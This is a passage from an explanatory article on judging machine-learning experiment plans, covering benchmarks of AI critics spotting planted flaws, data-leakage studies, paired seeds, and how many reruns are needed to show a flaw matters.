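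The reviewers' verdicts aren't entirely independent of the labels either. Before learning which plan was which, they preferred the original in 123 cases and the tampered plan in 73, and were undecided in 14. Once told about the flaw, they accepted it as real and consequential in 52 of the 87 cases where they had not chosen the original. The explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may have persuaded them of a weak objection. Only one person reviewed each pair, so there is no second opinion to compare. (The first choice also isn't a fair measure of human skill, because the researchers used it mainly to make reviewers read both plans before learning the answer.)

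Some reviewers rejected a label because they thought the tampered design was a defensible alternative. Others thought the explanation of the flaw was wrong or speculative, and one wrote, "I doubt that the mentioned effect is real." Running both versions of the experiment might settle that doubt, which can't be done by rereading the plan.

### A single plan with nothing to compare it with

A critic in a real project usually has one plan and no corrected copy to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues tested this case by having models rate each plan separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original a higher average rating than its tampered copy in 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), where guessing would score 50%. Opus 5 was still the best model, but every model did worse than when it could compare the plans directly.

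In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well single plans can be judged, using real submissions instead of planted flaws. From 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, they kept those whose reviewers were reasonably confident and agreed about soundness. They also dropped papers with middling scores, which left 641 rated sound and 458 rated unsound. A language model reduced each paper to its hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results.

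Twelve models then judged the plans. On average they approved 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When instructed to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 36.2% of the sound plans and 19.9% of the unsound ones.

The table applies these rates to an imaginary batch of 100 plans, half of them sound.

| Critic and instructions | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are sound |
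|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 46 | 37 | 55% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 37 | 18 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 33 | 14 | 70% |

With ordinary instructions, the average model would be almost useless as a filter, raising the share of sound plans from 50% to 55%. Strict instructions raise the share more, but they also lead models to reject most of the sound plans. Their effect varies widely between models. GPT-5.4 was the best critic under ordinary instructions, but it rejected every plan in the benchmark under strict ones.

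The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, so their ratings may reflect results that the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results, one researcher per plan. The models approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound, and 65.3% of those in the same sample that were unsound by the reviewers' ratings. The models' leniency therefore doesn't depend on which labels are used.

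But the published scores imply that the reviewers and the researchers who read only the plans disagreed on 67 of the 327 plans. In 50 of these cases, the reviewers had rated the full paper sound but the researcher rejected the plan. The shortened plan may have left out an important control, good results may have made the reviewers more generous, or the reviewers and the researcher may have had different standards. Experts who read only the plan can therefore also reject experiments that look sound in the full paper.

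The models do respond to serious faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler faults are harder to find, but newer models may be better at it. The study included Opus 4.6 but not Opus 5, which did far better on the planted flaws.

### Choosing a run that could separate the explanations

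A critic who suspects a confound can do more than approve or reject a plan. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, proposes a rule for choosing which experiment to run next when a result has several possible explanations. Each explanation predicts an outcome for each possible run, and the rule picks the run on which the predictions differ most:

score of a run = sum, over all explanations, of probability × (predicted result − average prediction)²

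The average prediction is weighted by the explanations' probabilities. Suppose the new method reached 84% on urgent messages either because it is better or because it had 20,000 extra training messages, and the two explanations are equally likely. Both predict that an exact repeat will return 84%, so the repeat scores zero. The missing control is to train the old method on 50,000 messages. The first explanation predicts that it will then reach 81%, and the second predicts 84%. The average is 82.5%, so the control scores 0.5 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 1.5² = 2.25 and ranks above the repeat under the rule.

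Guo tested the rule on classifiers of handwritten digits with planted shortcuts. There were six possible explanations for a classifier's performance and seven possible tests, such as removing a shortcut.

| How the first test was chosen | Correct explanation identified after one test |
|---|---|
| Highest expected accuracy | 62.0% |
| At random | 82.9% |
| Guo's rule | 88.7% |
| Highest expected information | 93.3% |

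The last row shows an established method that needs more computation. Both this method and Guo's rule identified every explanation after two tests, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant.

In this test, choosing the experiment with the highest expected accuracy was worse than picking at random for finding out why a classifier performed as it did. This result is the most relevant to AI research agents, because many of them choose experiments by how much they expect a score to improve. The test was small and artificial, but the reason for the result applies generally, because a run that should score well under every explanation can't distinguish between them.

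The rule requires a list of explanations and a forecast for each. In simulations with five explanations and four tests, it identified the right explanation every time when the forecasts were accurate, but only 65% of the time when they contained large random errors. It also can't identify the true explanation if the list omits it. For example, if nobody has thought of the extra training data, using the rule will never lead to a control for it.

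### What a plan cannot settle, and why to read it first

The label "flawed" in the 1,858 pairs rests on the judgement of the models that planted and checked the flaws, and of one person who judged a sample. Ebadian and colleagues did not run both versions of each experiment and compare the results, and they acknowledge that some design choices can't be settled from a written plan. Their benchmark is evidence of how well models recognise a less sound design, but not of how often the flaw would change the conclusion.

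In one of their examples, a tampered plan left failed attempts out of a system's win rate. The model called this a red flag when the original plan came first, and praised it when the order was reversed. Suppose the system makes 100 attempts, winning 45, losing 15 and failing to finish 40. Its win rate is 75% if the failures are excluded and 45% if they are counted. If a rival finishes all its attempts and wins 60%, excluding the failures changes which system leads. But if the first system wins 70, loses 28 and fails to finish only 2, its win rate is 71% without the failures and 70% with them, so it leads either way. The plan has the same flaw in both cases, and only a run can show how many attempts fail. Rescoring that run would then be enough to correct the win rate.

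This objection is weaker against reading plans than against relying on them for a final verdict. Before a run there is no conclusion to overturn, and changing a sentence about failed attempts takes almost no effort, so the change is worth making even if it turns out not to matter. Fixing the same flaw after the run may require retraining, as it did in the civil war studies.

Some flaws also prevent an experiment from testing its claim whatever the results, so a critic can reject it as a test of that claim without running it. The AI-written paper about crop pests used no pictures of pests, so no accuracy figure could have supported a conclusion about recognising them. If a plan tests a method for long documents only on short ones, neither success nor failure will show whether the method works on long ones.

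Objections that require an extra condition need more care. Adding every control a critic suggests could multiply the cost of a project, and Ho and colleagues' test with strict instructions shows how easily a demanding critic rejects sound work. An extra run can wait if none of its plausible results would change the conclusion.

Researchers could test critics by the same standard by running both versions of some of the pairs that need less compute, with several seeds each. This would show how many planted flaws change the result, and whether the flaws that models miss are mostly ones that don't change it.

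## How much rerunning shows that a flaw matters

The most direct way to find out whether a flaw matters is to run the experiment both with and without it. The two versions should use the same data, the same split into training and test sets and the same seeds, so that they differ only in the flaw. Statisticians call this a paired design because every flawed run has a corrected partner. The result is a subtraction:

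effect on a score = score with the flaw − score without it

When the claim is that one method beats another, the effect on the lead matters more:

effect on the lead = lead with the flaw − lead without it

A leak can make both scores wrong without changing the lead, as happened in one comparison from the civil war studies.

### Why both versions need the same seeds

If a seed happens to produce a helpful order of training examples, it may help both the flawed and the corrected version, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared luck. Udit Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, worked out how much this saves. If the two versions' scores vary equally between seeds and have a correlation of ρ, then r paired runs are as informative as

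r / (1 − ρ)

unpaired runs. A correlation of 0.5 makes each run worth two, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth ten. Pairing gains nothing if the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

He tried this on a simulated economy in which an AI-trained government sets taxes, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth (0 means everyone owns the same, 1 means one household owns everything) by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave −0.097 to 0.018, which is too wide to show whether inequality fell. He tested only one simulator, and the correlation may be much weaker in other kinds of training, so it is worth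 measuring in a few trial runs.

Giving both versions the same seed is not always enough to pair them. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, points out that two programs may use their random numbers in different orders. If the corrected version trains on 150 fewer messages, for example, the same seed will produce a different shuffle of the messages. It is safer to generate the shared random choices once, save them and use them in both versions.

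### Average effects on 2,047 datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used a paired design to measure many flaws on the same collection of 2,047 datasets. Each dataset is a table with a binary outcome to predict, and the median one has about 1,900 rows. Most of the experiments used logistic regression and random forests, with five-fold cross-validation.

| Flaw | Average change in AUC |
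|---|---|
| Scaling the inputs with the test data included | 0.000 |
| Deciding when to stop training by looking at the test data | +0.008 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, test data included | +0.021 |
| Mixing past and future rows (14 datasets with real dates) | +0.023 |
| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | +0.045 |

Scaling puts all the inputs on a similar range, for example by subtracting each one's average. Doing this before splitting the data had almost no effect here, though textbooks often warn against it. Even on samples of 50 rows, scaling before the split added only about 0.005.

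The figure for choosing models by test score is harder to interpret. In the flawed version, Roth tested ten models and kept the one with the best test score. In the clean version, he picked one at random. The versions therefore differ both in whether they use test scores to choose a model and in whether they try to find a good one at all. A better clean version would choose by validation score. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain on datasets of typical size. At 10,000 rows, he attributes about 90% of the gain to real differences in model quality, which are not leakage.

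The gain from picking the best seed fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, so Roth considers it practically gone by then. But the figures for 5,000 rows and above come from a smaller group of larger datasets. If the gain were pure luck and shrank with the square root of the number of rows, as he suggests, it would still be about 0.037 at 5,000, so the change of datasets may explain part of the drop. In a separate experiment, picking the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the average of 0.045.

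Training on earlier rows and testing on later ones corrects for time leakage, but it also lowers scores because the first few models have less training data. Roth therefore added a control with equally small training sets in shuffled order, and counted only the remaining gap as leakage. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where he expected no effect, the gap was −0.006. The average gap for the 14 datasets with real dates was 0.023, but this is much less certain because only 8 of them showed a positive effect. The largest effect, in credit card fraud data, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full set of 284,000.

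Roth also compared logistic regression with a random forest on 100 datasets using six common measures, and the winner depended on the measure in 31% of the datasets. Some of these results must have been close, since changing only the forest's seed reverses the winner about 10% of the time. Rescoring is enough to check whether the winner depends on the measure.

Another experiment tested the confidence intervals that researchers often report with cross-validation. They treat the scores from the five folds as independent results and calculate a 95% interval from their spread. Roth compared these intervals with the AUC on a large set of held-out rows, and only 55% of them contained it. The folds aren't independent, because any two of the five models share most of their training data. Some of the misses are also due to error in the held-out AUC, which is itself an estimate. Still, anyone who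 uses ordinary cross-validation intervals to decide whether a corrected lead is real will be far too confident.

These results come from a preprint by a single author, who also develops software for preventing such errors. He used language models as principal tools for the implementation and writing, and has not released the raw results. He set aside half of the datasets for confirmation, and all the effects he could test appeared there too. But both halves went through the same experimental procedure, so an effect caused by a flaw in that procedure would have appeared in both. The study covers only tabular data, and none of its main experiments used neural networks.

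### One leak on eight datasets

In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Ankit Sharma (2026) ran a smaller benchmark and reported results for every dataset. He tested five leaks on eight datasets, with three types of model and five splits each, for 600 paired comparisons. The table shows the increase in AUC in percentage points (0.01 each).

| Dataset | AUC without leakage | Categories replaced by average outcome | Inputs chosen with test labels | Test rows copied into training |
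|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Affairs | 0.703 | 9.79 | 0.35 | 3.57 |
| Synthetic, many inputs | 0.735 | 4.40 | 3.22 | 4.82 |
| Synthetic, small | 0.849 | 2.98 | 5.11 | 2.57 |
| ANES96 vote | 0.957 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Digits | 0.983 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Iris | 0.991 | 0.53 | 4.94 | −0.02 |
| Wine | 0.997 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 2.42 | 1.93 | 1.52 |

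The leak in the third column comes from target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its rows. Suppose a category has one row in the test set and four other rows, two of them positive. If the average includes the test row, it is 3/5 when that row is positive and 2/5 when it is negative, so the encoded value partly reveals that row's outcome. With fifty rows in the category, the test row's outcome would change the average by only 0.02. Sharma found the same pattern with logistic regression: the leak added 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with about fifty.

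He assigned the categories at random, so they contained no real information. This makes it easy to attribute the increase to the leak, but a real category that predicts the outcome might behave differently. His notes on the code mention "corrected main target-encoding runs", which suggests that an earlier version of this comparison had a mistake.

The same leak added 9.79 points on the Fair Affairs survey but only 0.01 on Wine, where the clean model already scored 0.997 and had almost no room to improve. But a high clean score doesn't guarantee that a leak is harmless. The clean score of 0.991 on Iris left less than one point to gain, yet choosing inputs with the test labels added 4.94 points in a test where Sharma had added 150 columns of random noise. The clean version of that test had to choose its inputs from data that included the noise, so it started from a lower score.

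A large dataset doesn't prevent the problem either. Fair Affairs, the largest of the eight with 6,366 rows, still had only about five rows in each invented category.

The civil war leaks favoured the more complex models, but other leaks can favour the simpler one. Copying test rows into the training set raised the random forest's AUC by 2.55 points and logistic regression's by 0.65, giving the forest an unearned advantage of 1.9 points. Using the test labels to choose inputs gave logistic regression an unearned advantage of about 1.8 points.

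### Why an average can't replace the rerun

Subtracting a flaw's average effect from the reported score would often be a poor substitute for rerunning the experiment, because the effect can vary widely between datasets. Roth's figures for choosing a model by test score imply that the average increase of 0.040 is accurate to about 0.002, but that the increase varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.043. Adding more datasets would make the average more precise without making the effect on the next dataset easier to predict. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, a 2018 paper on comparing algorithms, accordingly treats the number of problems and the number of runs on each problem as separate choices.

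The averages also depend on how people group the flaws. In Sharma's benchmark, including the test data when filling in missing values lowered AUC by 0.11 points on average. A critic who relied on that figure would have dismissed the joint imputation in the civil war study, where the program also used the outcomes. Averages for different flaws also can't be added. When Roth combined four leaks, the total effect was usually much smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

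The averages still help in deciding what to check first. If a plan both scales its inputs too early and picks its model by test score, the first rerun should correct the model selection. But if the conclusion depends on a lead of 0.03, neither Roth's 0.040 nor Sharma's 2.42 points can show whether that lead is real.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between seeds and how small a difference, d, the critic needs to detect. If the scores in each condition have a standard deviation of σ, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n) with n independent runs per condition.

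Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they will detect a true difference of size d 80% of the time, and will see a difference that isn't there 5% of the time. For this, d must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the power), which gives

runs per condition = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/d)² = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounded the 15.7 up to 16 so that medical statisticians could remember it.

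| What the critic wants to detect | Runs needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of one standard deviation | 16 per condition | 32 |
| The same difference, in pairs with a correlation of 0.5 | about 8 pairs | 16 |
| A difference of half a standard deviation | 63 per condition | 126 |
| An interaction of one standard deviation, in a two-by-two design | 32 per cell | 128 |

Halving the difference between two methods quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. If the accuracy of each urgent-message method varies by about 1 point between seeds, a handful of runs is enough to confirm a 3-point lead, but confirming a half-point lead takes 63 runs per method.

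The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed in small experiments because it treats the standard deviation as known. By Lehr's calculation, 16 runs per condition actually give 78% power, and 6 give 72%. An exact calculation for the paired case in the table gives ten pairs instead of eight.

An example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, a 2018 guide to reinforcement learning experiments, fits the formula. The difference between two algorithms was not significant with five seeds each but became significant with ten (p = 0.0037), when the averages were 3,690 and 5,323. The standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454, so the formula gives about ten runs per condition.

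In practice, the standard deviation has to come from a pilot. Krishnamachari suggests about ten seeds, but an estimate from ten runs is rough. If it leads to 16 runs per condition, the number needed could be anywhere from about 8 to 53, so it is sensible to recalculate as more results come in.

Runs are also easy to miscount. Krishnamachari describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million independent results. Similarly, 10,000 test answers from one trained model give a precise score for that model, but they don't show how much the score would change if someone trained it again. Logistic regression gives the same result with every new seed, so the critic has to vary the data split instead, though results from overlapping splits are not independent.

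### Testing the corrected lead or the change in the lead

To check a claim that a new method beats an old one, a critic usually needs only two conditions, the old and new methods without the flaw. To show that the flaw changed the new method's lead, the critic needs four conditions, each method with and without the flaw. The change is the difference between the lead with the flaw and the lead without it, which statisticians call an interaction.

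Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* why this takes so many more runs. With N runs in total, the standard error of a simple difference is 2σ/√N, and that of an interaction is 4σ/√N. Detecting an interaction of one standard deviation with 80% power therefore takes (2.8 × 4)², or about 125 runs, rounded up to 128 so that each of the four cells has 32. On one machine, that is about 21 hours if each run takes ten minutes, or about four months if each takes a day. Using the same seeds in all four cells can reduce the number of runs needed.

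The title's factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half as large as the simple difference. It doesn't apply when a flaw accounts for the entire lead, because the interaction is then as large as the lead. Even then, a critic who keeps the same number of runs per cell will often miss the flaw. If the original comparison had 80% power, the larger design would have only 51%, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. If the flaw accounts for 70% of the lead, each cell needs about four times as many runs as each original condition had.

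A lead that is statistically significant before a flaw is corrected but not after doesn't show that the flaw was responsible for the lead. Suppose the lead was 1.0 points before correction and 0.7 after, each with a standard error of 0.4. Only the first is significant, but if the two results are independent, the change of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.57 and could easily be due to chance.

The opposite mistake is to call a flaw harmless because removing it made no significant difference. A small experiment might miss a large effect. Krishnamachari recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, and calling two results equivalent only if the whole 95% interval is within that limit. If a critic decides that a change of less than 1 point in the lead is unimportant, an interval from −0.4 to 0.8 shows that the flaw was harmless in this sense, but an interval from −2 to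 4 is inconclusive.

Small reruns can also make a flaw look worse than it is. In an example from Gelman with 10% power, the statistically significant results overstate the true effect more than threefold on average. A critic who tries many quick reruns and reports only the dramatic ones will therefore exaggerate the flaw, just like a researcher who reports only the best experiment.

### The cheapest test for each flaw

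We derived the following table from the cases and calculations above. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes that the researchers saved their models' predictions.

| Flaw | Cheapest test that could settle it | What must be retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Measure doesn't match the claim | Rescore with a suitable measure | Nothing |
| Some test items are also in the training data | Rescore on the clean items | Nothing |
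| Most test items are also in the training data | Make new splits without repeats | Both methods, on every split |
| Preprocessing used the test data | Repeat it using the training data only | Both methods, in every fold |
| An input contains the outcome | Remove that input | Both methods |
| Only the best seed was reported | Average all the seeds | Nothing if the other scores exist |
| Final model chosen by test score | Find the test score of the model with the best validation score | Nothing, unless earlier test scores also guided the search |
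| Program tuned on all the available data | Score it on new data | Nothing |
| Baseline had less tuning | Give it as many trials as the new method | The baseline |
| Obvious simple method is missing | Run it under the same conditions | The missing method |
| Conditions differ in a second way | Train the old method with the new one's advantage | The old method, or all four combinations if the effect may vary |
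| Claim is about the future, but the split mixes dates | Train on earlier data and test on later data | Both methods, plus a control with equally small training sets |

Rescoring on the clean items takes the least work, but it may not be enough. A critic should count those items first, because there may be almost none, as was probably the case in the AI-written workshop paper.

The last column is also correct only if the old results are good enough to reuse. If the original researchers ran the new method only once, its score may be lucky, and the critic has to run both methods several times even though only the baseline was at fault. If they published so many runs that the average is practically exact, the critic only has to run the corrected baseline, and the 15.7 in the formula falls to about 7.9.

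### When to stop early

Sometimes a critic can rule out a reversal without running anything. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 test messages leaked into training, and the new method leads by 30 correct answers. Even if the new method got all 20 right from memory and the old method got them all wrong, the new method would still lead by 10 on the other 980. Removing the leaked messages therefore can't reverse the ranking, although a lead of 10 might well be due to chance. If 150 messages had leaked, they could account for the whole lead, and the critic would need to rescore both methods without them.

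If rescoring removes the lead, the critic can also stop, because the reported evidence no longer supports the claim.

Stopping a series of runs early is riskier. If a critic checks the result at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, the chance of finding a difference that isn't there rises to about 14%. The critic can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by planning the five checks and dividing the 5% among them, so that each uses a 1% level.

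A pilot can also show that the full test isn't worth running. If the reported lead is 0.2 points and scores vary between seeds by 1 point, the formula gives 393 runs per condition. For most purposes, it would make more sense to say that nobody has shown which method is better.

### When no rerun is enough

More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from training, but they don't add events to the test set. With only 11 civil wars in the test set, a thousand new seeds would still not have provided enough data to compare two forecasting models.

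A rerun also can't correct for information that has been lost. Suppose a medical dataset has several rows per patient. If a patient's rows are split between the training and test sets, a model may score well by recognising the patient. Keeping all of a patient's rows in the same set would prevent this, but it requires knowing which rows belong to whom. Roth notes that people who upload public datasets usually remove such identifiers. He could test this kind of leak on only one dataset, about clicks on advertisements, where it added about 0.01. For most of the others, nobody can tell whether the leak exists without the original records.

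### Checking the critic's rerun

A rerun can have any of the flaws it is meant to expose. For example, a critic who gives the old method two hundred trials and the new method forty has made the comparison unfair to the new method instead of the old one.

The critic should first repeat the experiment exactly, to check that their copy matches the original. If the copy scores 79% where the paper reports 84%, a difference after correcting the flaw could come from the copy rather than the flaw. Once the copy reproduces the reported score, the critic can change one thing at a time.

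The rerun also needs a case where the true effect is known to be zero. Roth's test of choosing models by test score included a case with only one candidate. With nothing to choose between, the flawed and clean versions should have had the same average score, but the flawed version scored 0.021 lower. Over 2,047 datasets, that gap is about 25 standard errors from zero, which is too large to be noise, as Roth suggests it is. The two versions must have differed in something besides the leak, perhaps because one scored a model on a single test set and the other used cross-validation. If the same difference was present with ten candidates, the true effect of choosing by test score was nearer 0.06 than 0.04.

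As the opposite check, the critic can plant an error by copying a known share of the test answers into the training data. If the rerun shows no effect, it probably can't detect a natural leak of that size either. The critic can also run a quick test by shuffling the outcomes at random. The AUC should then be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher figure would mean that the corrected version still leaks.

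Krishnamachari advises writing down the rules for excluding failed runs before seeing any results, and reporting how many runs those rules exclude. This matters when the correction makes training less stable. If 3 of 16 corrected runs crash and the critic drops them without saying so, the average covers only the 13 that finished. The crashes may also be a result worth reporting.

A critic who tests many suspected flaws needs a stricter standard for each. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if every flaw is harmless. An AI critic can produce twenty suspicions about one experiment, so it should report every rerun, including those that left the conclusion unchanged.
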